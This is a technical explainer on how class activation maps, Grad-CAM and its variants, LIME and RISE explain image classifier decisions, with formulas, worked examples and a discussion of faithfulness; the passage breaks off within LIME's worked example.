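# Class activation maps, LIME and RISE: how they explain a classifier's decisions, and whether single explanations describe a class

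## What is a post-hoc explanation of a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow", "goldfish" or "tennis ball". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Such a network outputs a label and a degree of confidence, but no reason for either. Class activation maps, LIME and RISE each supply a reason by producing a picture that marks the parts of an image that supported a particular label. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced RISE, short for Randomized Input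 Sampling for Explanation.

### Classifiers and class scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through its layers, and the last layer produces one number per class, called the class score. The class with the highest score becomes the label. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a network trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. That network computes 1,000 class scores for every picture.

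Raw class scores can take any value. A final step called softmax usually converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Here $S_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image raw scores of 5 for "cow", 3 for "horse" and 1 for "dog". The probability of "cow" is then 0.87. If the score for "horse" drops to 1, the probability of "cow" rises to 0.96, although its raw score is still 5. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores to study one class by itself. Class activation maps also explain the raw score, whereas LIME and RISE normally explain the probability.

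A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. This produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and the last convolutional layer outputs 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6 cells. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to things like dog faces and birds' legs. Zeiler and Fergus also found a late feature map that responded to the grass behind the objects. Feature maps keep the spatial arrangement of the image, so an activation in the top left of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the image.

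A vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a vector called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds position information to each token and puts an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence. In every layer, an operation called self-attention lets all tokens exchange information, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer, while a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values. The class scores come from the final state of the class token. Convolutional networks and vision transformers are both in current use. *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026), for instance, examines three convolutional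 networks and two vision transformers.

### Explaining a decision after training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two things people may want from an interpretable model, transparency and post-hoc explanations. A model is transparent if a person can follow how it works. A small decision tree may qualify, because a reader can trace the path from the input to the answer. A post-hoc explanation gives information about a prediction without describing the mechanism behind it. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model without changing how it decides. Lipton compares this with human decisions, which people can explain even though nobody can find the reasons by examining their brains. The comparison also suggests the main risk, which is that an explanation can be wrong even when it is useful and given sincerely.

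For images the usual form of explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. It has the size of the image and gives each location an importance for one class, normally drawn as colours over the original picture. The simplest way to make one is to cover parts of the image and watch the score. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the score of the class of interest.
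2. Cover one patch with the grey square and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one. The fall is the importance of that patch.
4. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.

In symbols, the importance of region $r$ for class $c$ in image $x$ is $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-r})$, where $f_c$ is the class score and $x_{-r}$ is the image with that region covered. Suppose the photograph scores 0.90 for "cow" when intact, 0.35 with the cow's head covered, and 0.89 with a corner of the sky covered. The head then has an importance of 0.55 and the corner of the sky 0.01. A negative value would mean that covering the region raised the score.

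One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". The method can also reveal that a network uses features its developers did not want it to use. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) applied it to a network that should have relied on callosities, the patches of rough skin on a whale's head, but part of the area highlighted in the heatmap was water and splashes.

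Occlusion is slow. Moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 image requires 625 runs of the classifier. Occlusion can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If a photograph contains two cows, covering either one leaves the other in view, so the score may hardly fall and both cows appear unimportant. The alteration itself may also affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of image on a plain background may lead a classifier to answer "balloon", whatever the piece contains. LIME and RISE also hide parts of the image, but they hide many regions at once in random combinations.

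### What a method needs, and how much it explains

Occlusion only requires someone to submit images and read the scores. Methods with this property are model-agnostic, and they work the same way on a convolutional network, a vision transformer or a classifier that is not a neural network. Architecture-specific methods need particular internal layers or gradients (a gradient measures how fast the score changes as some internal value changes), so only people with access to the model's internals can use them. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that many networks in healthcare are proprietary, so outsiders cannot analyze their layers.

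A post-hoc explanation is produced after the model is trained, but the method that produces it can still depend on what is inside the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) states that many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic but that they need not be. The literature has sometimes treated the two terms as equivalent. For example, *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) gives "model-agnostic methods" as another name for post-hoc interpretations.

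Class activation maps, for example, originally required a convolutional network in which global average pooling, a step that replaces each feature map by its average, comes directly before the output layer. When a network lacked this arrangement, Zhou and colleagues removed some of its layers, added the pooling step and trained the result further. The map then explains the rebuilt network, so the term "post-hoc" fits only loosely. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to avoid this rebuilding, but still requires access to the layers of a convolutional network.

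Explanations also differ in how much of the classifier's behaviour they cover. An instance-level explanation, which many authors call "local", accounts for the output on one input. A class-level explanation would describe the features and rules by which the model assigns a class across all the inputs it may receive. Many authors use the word "global" here, but not always in the same sense. Chockler and colleagues use it for explaining an entire class, while Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, use it for the overall logic of the model.

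An explanation that is accurate for one input may not be accurate for the classifier as a whole, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a feature can matter globally without mattering near a given input, or the reverse. For example, grass might raise the score for "cow" in most photographs but play no part in a close-up of a cow's face. A correct explanation of the close-up would then leave out the grass, which would mislead a reader who took it as a description of the class.

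The two distinctions are independent. A model-agnostic method can explain a whole class, for example by fitting a simple surrogate model to the classifier's outputs on many inputs, and an architecture-specific method can be limited to a single image, as class activation maps are. The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Model-agnostic? | What one heatmap covers |
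|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | Feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the weights that link them to the class | No | One class in one image |
| LIME | Scores for altered copies of the image | Yes | One class in one image |
| RISE | Scores for masked copies of the image | Yes | One class in one image |

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, classify both class activation mapping and LIME as post-hoc and local, but class activation mapping as model-specific and LIME as model-agnostic. Less careful reviews often omit this distinction and list such methods together as post-hoc tools, which can make them seem interchangeable.

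### The "class" in "class activation map"

A class activation map shows where in an image the evidence for a class lies. The user chooses the image and the class, and changing either one changes the map, so it does not show what the network has learned about the class in general, as its name might suggest. Zhou and colleagues show the effect of changing the class with a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" covers the rounded upper part, and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below, although the image and the network are the same.

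The chosen class does not have to be the correct one. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photograph of several sheep in which a standard network had also predicted "cow". The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. From this, they suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but a single heatmap cannot confirm this hypothesis about the class "sheep".

Something closer to a portrait of a class does exist. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the raw score of one class, with a penalty on large pixel values:

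$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is an artificial image that combines different aspects of the class's appearance and does not correspond to any particular photograph. In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues also compute a "class saliency map", which ranks the pixels of one given image by their influence on the score. Despite its name, this map explains the score of that one image, while the artificial image represents the class itself. Class activation maps, like saliency maps, explain one image at a time.

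### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap may misrepresent how the classifier reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to image classifiers.

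In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial classifier. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a score of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) interpret such failures as a sign that grass has become an unintended predictor of "cow". Cows in training photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting the grass. A few photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. Its error rate rose from 19% at the camera locations used in training to 41% at new ones, although the animals came from the same region in both cases.

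Suppose a cow detector relies on grass. A faithful heatmap for "cow" should then highlight the grass. Most people would find this map disappointing and might well blame the explanation method. A map that outlined the animal would look better, but it would hide the fault the user needs to know about. Any test that scores a heatmap by its overlap with the object has the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that correctly includes the road will score lower when tested against a box drawn around the car. However, a heatmap that highlights grass doesn't prove that the classifier relies on grass, because the map may come from a poor explanation method applied to a sound classifier.

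Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also argue that explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful. Their example is an imagined system for text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though every explanation would be false.

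The remaining option is to test the model itself, for example by deleting the highlighted parts of an input to see whether the score falls. Such tests measure faithfulness only indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose.

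## How are class activation maps computed, and what do they highlight?

A class activation map divides the raw score of one class among the regions of an image. The division is exact for a network that ends in global average pooling, because the score is a sum of contributions from each region. Grad-CAM extends the method to other convolutional networks, where the division is only approximate and the map may highlight regions that had no influence on the score.

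### Deriving the map from the class score

Zhou and colleagues use the last convolutional layer. Here, $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ of the grid, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$ in the output layer. A large positive weight means that the pattern channel $k$ responds to counts in favour of the class.

1. The pooling step adds up each feature map: $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$.
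2. The output layer multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results: $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$.
3. Putting the first formula into the second and swapping the two sums gives $S_c = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$.

The inner sum is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The network computes a class score by summing each channel over all positions and then taking a weighted sum of the channels. A class activation map takes the weighted sum at each position first. The order of summation doesn't affect the total, so the map's values add up to the class score, $S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$.

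Zhou and colleagues call the pooling step an average but write it as a sum. A true average would divide every score by the number of grid cells, which doesn't change the pattern of the map. Most output layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each class score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy. In a network that keeps its bias, the map adds up to the class score minus the bias. *CAPE* (2024), which proposes a probabilistic version of the method, puts the bias back for this reason.

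### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has two channels and a grid of 2 by 2 cells. Channel 1 responds to a muzzle in the top left of the image, and channel 2 to pointed ears in the bottom right:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class "dog" has weights of 1 and 0.5 for the two channels, and "cat" has weights of −0.5 and 2. The maps are then:

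$$M_{dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{cat} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The values in the dog map add up to 5 and those in the cat map to 2, which are the two class scores. If there are no other classes, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat".

The bottom-right cell adds 1 to the score for "dog", so the dog map shows it as support, but it also adds 4 to the score for "cat". Without the ears, the scores would be 4 and −2, and the probability of "dog" would rise to 0.998. A region can therefore raise a class's raw score and still make that class less probable.

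To display a map, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and usually sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the highest is 1. The brightest cell of the cat map is then as bright as the brightest cell of the dog map, even though the network has almost ruled out "cat". *CAPE* points out that rescaled maps are not comparable across classes, and that their values show relative importance within a map, not contribution to the outcome.

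### Grad-CAM

Zhou and colleagues' derivation needs a single weight for each channel and class, which only a pooling network has. Selvaraju and colleagues obtain a substitute from gradients. For a chosen image and class, Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the network and store the feature maps of a convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the raw class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
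3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each channel to get one weight per channel, $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, and replace negative values by zero. This last operation is called ReLU.

$$L_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y) \right)$$

In a pooling network, weighting each channel by its average gradient gives the class activation map again. If pooling sums the activations, raising any activation in channel $k$ by one unit raises the class score by $w_k^c$, so every gradient in the channel equals $w_k^c$, and so does their average. If pooling averages the activations, each gradient is $w_k^c / Z$, where $Z$ is the number of cells, and the constant $Z$ disappears when software rescales the map.

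The only remaining difference is the ReLU. In the example it leaves the dog map alone, but changes the cat map to:

$$L_{cat} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This adds up to 4, while the score for "cat" is 2. The map no longer accounts for the score because ReLU has removed the muzzle, which counted against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they left it out and used the maps to find objects, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but a user who wants to know why the network rejected a class needs the negative cells. For such cases, the same paper describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. For "cat" in the example, it would highlight only the muzzle, because removing that region would make the network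 more confident of a cat.

### Coarse regions that distinguish the class

The maps are much coarser than the images. Selvaraju and colleagues' maps for the widely used networks AlexNet and VGG-16 have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Other networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth outlines in published heatmaps come from interpolating between cells. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the maps can miss thin objects such as bicycles, and that a coarse map of a cat doesn't show why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps were worse because those layers respond to local details rather than to object parts.

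Within these limits, the maps tend to highlight the parts that distinguish a class from others. Zhou and colleagues found that the maps for "briard" (a breed of dog) and "hen" highlighted the animal's head, and those for "barbell" highlighted the plates at the ends of the bar. In photographs of people brushing their teeth or cutting trees, the maps highlighted the toothbrush and the chainsaw. The network had learned only to recognise objects, so Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its pooled features to recognise the actions. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to trace the outlines of people, the map for one photograph covered the faces but not the clothes, probably because faces are better evidence for "person". A dark area on an animal's body thus means that the body added little to this class score, not that the network failed to detect it.

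The type of pooling affects how much of an object the map highlights. Some earlier work used max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation of each feature map. With average pooling, every further part of the object that the network detects raises the score, whereas with max pooling only the most telling part counts. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network both ways, classification accuracy was similar, but average pooling located objects slightly better, with a localization error of 43.0% against 45.3%.

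### Finding objects without training on their locations

Zhou and colleagues presented their maps mainly as a way to locate objects. In the ImageNet localisation task, a system names up to five classes for a photograph and draws boxes around the objects. The answer counts as correct only if the right class comes with a well-placed box. Fully supervised systems learn from boxes that people have drawn, but Zhou and colleagues trained their networks on class labels alone and derived the boxes from the maps. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, took the largest connected region and drew a box around it. For their best result, they drew a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third.

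| System | Training data | Top-5 localisation error (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with class activation maps, elaborate box rule | Class labels | 37.1% |
| GoogLeNet with class activation maps, simple box rule | Class labels | 42.9% |
| Pixel gradients (Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps) | Class labels | 46.4% |
| AlexNet | Class labels and boxes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Class labels and boxes | 26.7% |

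In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues emphasise the small gap between 37.1% and 34.2%, but the 34.2% came from AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Against GoogLeNet, which had the same basic architecture as their own network, the gap was more than ten percentage points, and they acknowledge that there was still a long way to go. Grad-CAM did about as well as the original method. With VGG-16 on the validation images, its error was 56.5% counting only the top class and 46.4% counting the top five, compared with 57.2% and 45.1% for class activation maps on a version of the same network with pooling.

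These results date from 2015 and 2016 and are now mostly of historical interest. They show that the feature maps retain information about where objects are, even though the network was trained without location labels. They are weaker evidence that a map explains a decision, since a classifier may rely on something outside the object's bounding box.

### How averaging the gradients can mislead

In a pooling network, all cells of a channel have the same weight, so averaging the gradients loses no information. In other networks, the weights can vary from cell to cell. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can then highlight places that the network did not use.

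A small example makes the problem clear. Suppose a network has one channel and no pooling step, and its output layer has a separate weight for each cell:

$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 8, all of it from the top-left cell. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. Both active cells receive a value of 2, although the bottom-right cell has a weight of zero and cannot affect the score. If that weight were −1, the average would still be positive, at 0.25, and Grad-CAM would highlight a cell that lowers the score by 4.

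HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} \, f_k(x,y)$$

In the example this gives 8 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. If a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, it computes the score by adding up these products and a bias, so the map can highlight only places that raised the score. This isn't guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the standard VGG-16. HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original class activation map are identical at the last convolutional layer of pooling networks such as ResNets and DenseNets, so the criticism of Grad-CAM doesn't apply to those networks.

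Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, relates Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff across all possible orders of joining. Cai treats the grid cells as players and the class score as the payoff. If the score is approximated by a linear function of the activations, each cell adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the cells, so its values don't follow the Shapley rule except in the layer just before pooling. Cai describes this averaging as a trade-off, since individual gradients can be noisy and the feature maps are more dependable.

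Draelos and Carin measured the difference in a ResNet and a DenseNet altered to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the cells' true contributions for all 20 object classes, while HiResCAM's matched them exactly, as its definition guarantees for such networks. Grad-CAM's errors confirm that the problem arises in trained networks. The paper also shows chest scans in which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for a lung abnormality while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map could wrongly conclude that the network had based its prediction on the wrong organ.

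People may nevertheless prefer Grad-CAM's maps to the more accurate ones from HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For "sofa", they chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused in 80% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 13%. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects.

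### Maps that "see through walls"

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network that could not use part of its input. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the next layer they fixed all weights from the bottom nine rows of cells at zero, so that no information from those rows could reach the output, and then trained the network on ImageNet. This made the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, invisible to the classifier. The network still had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0% of images, against 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

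Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. In one set they joined pieces of two photographs, and in the other they used an image generator to stack the animals. For each heatmap they divided the magnitude of the invisible part by the magnitude of the whole map (in both cases, the square root of the sum of squared values) and multiplied by 100. A correct map would score 0. On the joined photographs the averages were:

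| Method | Score for the invisible part |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |

These scores are not percentages of the highlighted area. A uniform map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM favours the visible part. But in this network any highlighting at the bottom is an error, and a user could not notice it because the map falls on a real animal of the right class. Eigen-CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps and ignores the class, did no better than a uniform map.

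The cause is again that Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. If a channel responds to fur and the network uses it in the upper half of the image, Grad-CAM also highlights fur in the lower half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in the half that the network cannot use. This is partly because random weights make positive and negative sums equally likely, and the ReLU keeps only the positive ones. The theorem alone is therefore weak evidence about trained networks, and the experiment is stronger evidence.

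HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients in the blocked rows are zero, but it makes the opposite error of showing pixels that could affect the score as irrelevant. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible. Each cell of the last layer draws on an area of the image much larger than the square it covers in the heatmap, so pixels between the two boundaries could affect the score through cells higher up. All the methods in this family share this imprecision because they lay a coarse grid over the image.

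### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Many variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change only the weights. Grad-CAM++ (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to fix Grad-CAM's tendency to miss repeated objects and to cover only part of an object. In the paper's example, three 80-cell feature maps respond to parts of an object that cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the small parts fade. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which makes the three weights equal. The example does not apply to pooling networks, where the gradient is the same in every cell. Cai also objects that dropping negative gradients too early confuses locating objects with explaining a score. A good map for "orchid" should not highlight the animals in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

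Score-CAM avoids using gradients, which can be noisy or close to zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, also found channels with what they call false confidence. In one photograph, the channel for an animal's head had the highest Grad-CAM weight of the three channels compared, but showing the network only the region that channel marked raised the class score least. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims everything outside the region it marks, and derives the channel's weight from the class score of the masked image. This resembles RISE, except that the masks come from the network instead of a random generator. Score-CAM has to run the network once for every channel, which makes it much slower than Grad-CAM. Cai reports that processing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a ResNet-50 took more than 32 hours with Score-CAM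 and 30 minutes with Grad-CAM.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) lets the gradient weights vary across the image and combines maps of different resolutions. The paper also reports a test of older methods, in which the network was damaged until it could no longer classify anything. A map that explains the classifier must change when this happens, but Eigen-CAM's maps still had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals, and those of another variant, LayerCAM, 0.920. Grad-CAM++ reached 0.683, and most other gradient-based methods were lower.

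More complex weights do not always help. Cai's ShapleyCAM also takes into account how the gradients change. A common test keeps only the parts of the image that the map highlights and measures the average percentage by which the network's confidence falls. With a ResNet-50, confidence fell by 13.85% for ShapleyCAM, 13.84% for Grad-CAM and 67.35% for maps with random channel weights.

### Recent theory: what the weights can and cannot mean

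Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that this creates a problem even for the original class activation maps. In the dog and cat example, add 1 to the weight of channel 1 for both classes. Both scores rise by 4, to 9 and 6, and the probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.05. But the cat map changes:

$$M_{cat} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

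The muzzle used to count against "cat" and now seems to count for it, yet the two networks give identical probabilities for every image. Subtracting a constant from the weights can likewise turn supporting regions into opposing ones. Training with softmax depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of weights over the other.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the result more generally. One can add any pattern at all to the HiResCAM maps of an image, and as long as every class receives the same pattern, the probabilities do not change. What stays fixed is the difference between the maps of two classes. In the example, the dog map minus the cat map is the same before and after the change of weights:

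$$M_{dog} - M_{cat} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This map shows that the muzzle favours "dog" over "cat" by 6 and that the ears favour "cat" by 3. Its values add up to 3, the difference between the scores, and with two classes this number alone determines the probability: $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.95$. With more classes, Setpal and Liu's formula uses the difference maps between the chosen class and each of the others:

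$$P_c = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(-\sum_{x,y} \left[M_c(x,y) - M_{c'}(x,y)\right]\right)}$$

Ordinary class activation maps are still not arbitrary, because a trained network has one definite set of weights and its map correctly divides the raw class score among image locations. But the label and the probability depend on how the scores of different classes compare, which a map for a single class doesn't show. In the dog map, for example, the ears raise the score for "dog" but make that label less probable.

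An obvious remedy is to apply Grad-CAM to the probability instead of the raw score. Cai proves that, before the ReLU, the resulting map is a weighted sum of exactly these differences:

$$E_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( M_c - M_k \right)$$

Here $M_c$ and $M_k$ are the raw-score maps for the chosen class and for each other class. The subtraction removes regions that support another class more strongly. In one of Cai's photographs, the raw-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog, but the probability map did not. However, the probability map fades as the network becomes more certain, because the probabilities of all the other classes approach zero. It failed to highlight an axolotl that the network recognised with near-total certainty. Cai therefore applies Grad-CAM to the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability, which keeps the comparison between classes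 and avoids the fading.

Oh and Noh instead copy the output layers of a trained network and retrain only the copy, as a set of independent yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. The original layers still choose the label, but the map comes from the copy. With a ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species, this reduced the average fall in confidence for class activation maps from 44% to 14%. Most other combinations also improved, but with VGG-16 on photographs of cars the figure rose from 31% to 44%. Even where the score improves, the method has a problem, because the map describes the weights of the retrained copy, which had no part in choosing the label.

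## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. For an image, it hides random combinations of regions, records the class score each time, and finds the weighted sum of regions that best reproduces those scores. The weights, which are the explanation, depend on how the user divides the image, what covers the hidden regions and how many altered copies LIME uses. Two runs on the same image can also give different weights.

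### The algorithm

For an image $x$ and a chosen class, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues has six steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make $N$ altered copies of the image. In each copy, keep a random subset of the superpixels and grey out the rest. A list of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which superpixels remain visible in the copy $z$.
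3. Run the classifier on every copy and note the probability $f(z)$ of the chosen class.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Select $K$ superpixels with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights in such a way that many become exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ superpixels have non-zero weights.
6. Fit a linear model to these $K$ superpixels by weighted least squares, and show those with positive weights.

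The linear model is a surrogate for the classifier near this one image. It has the form $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$, where $w_0$ is the intercept and $w_j$ is the amount that superpixel $j$ adds to the score when it is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation $\xi(x)$ as the surrogate that minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

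$G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, here linear models. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$. The second, $\Omega(g)$, measures the complexity of the surrogate. For images, it is zero if at most $K$ weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so an explanation can use at most $K$ superpixels. An exact search for the best $K$ superpixels would take too long, so LIME approximates it with Lasso.

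The local error is a weighted sum of squared differences over the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of altered copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \left[ g(z') - f(z) \right]^2 \, \pi_x(z), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

The function $\pi_x$ is an exponential kernel. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy, and the width $\sigma$ determines how fast the weight falls with distance. A common choice for $D$ is the Euclidean (L2) distance between the lists of ones and zeros, so $D^2$ is the number of hidden superpixels. With $\sigma = 1$, a copy with one hidden superpixel has a weight of 0.37, and a copy with three has a weight of 0.05.

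### A worked example

Suppose an image has three superpixels, A, B and C, and the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 if A is visible and 0.1 if it is not. There are eight possible copies:

| Visible superpixels | Class score | Weight ($\sigma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| B, C | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.14 |
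| C | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 |

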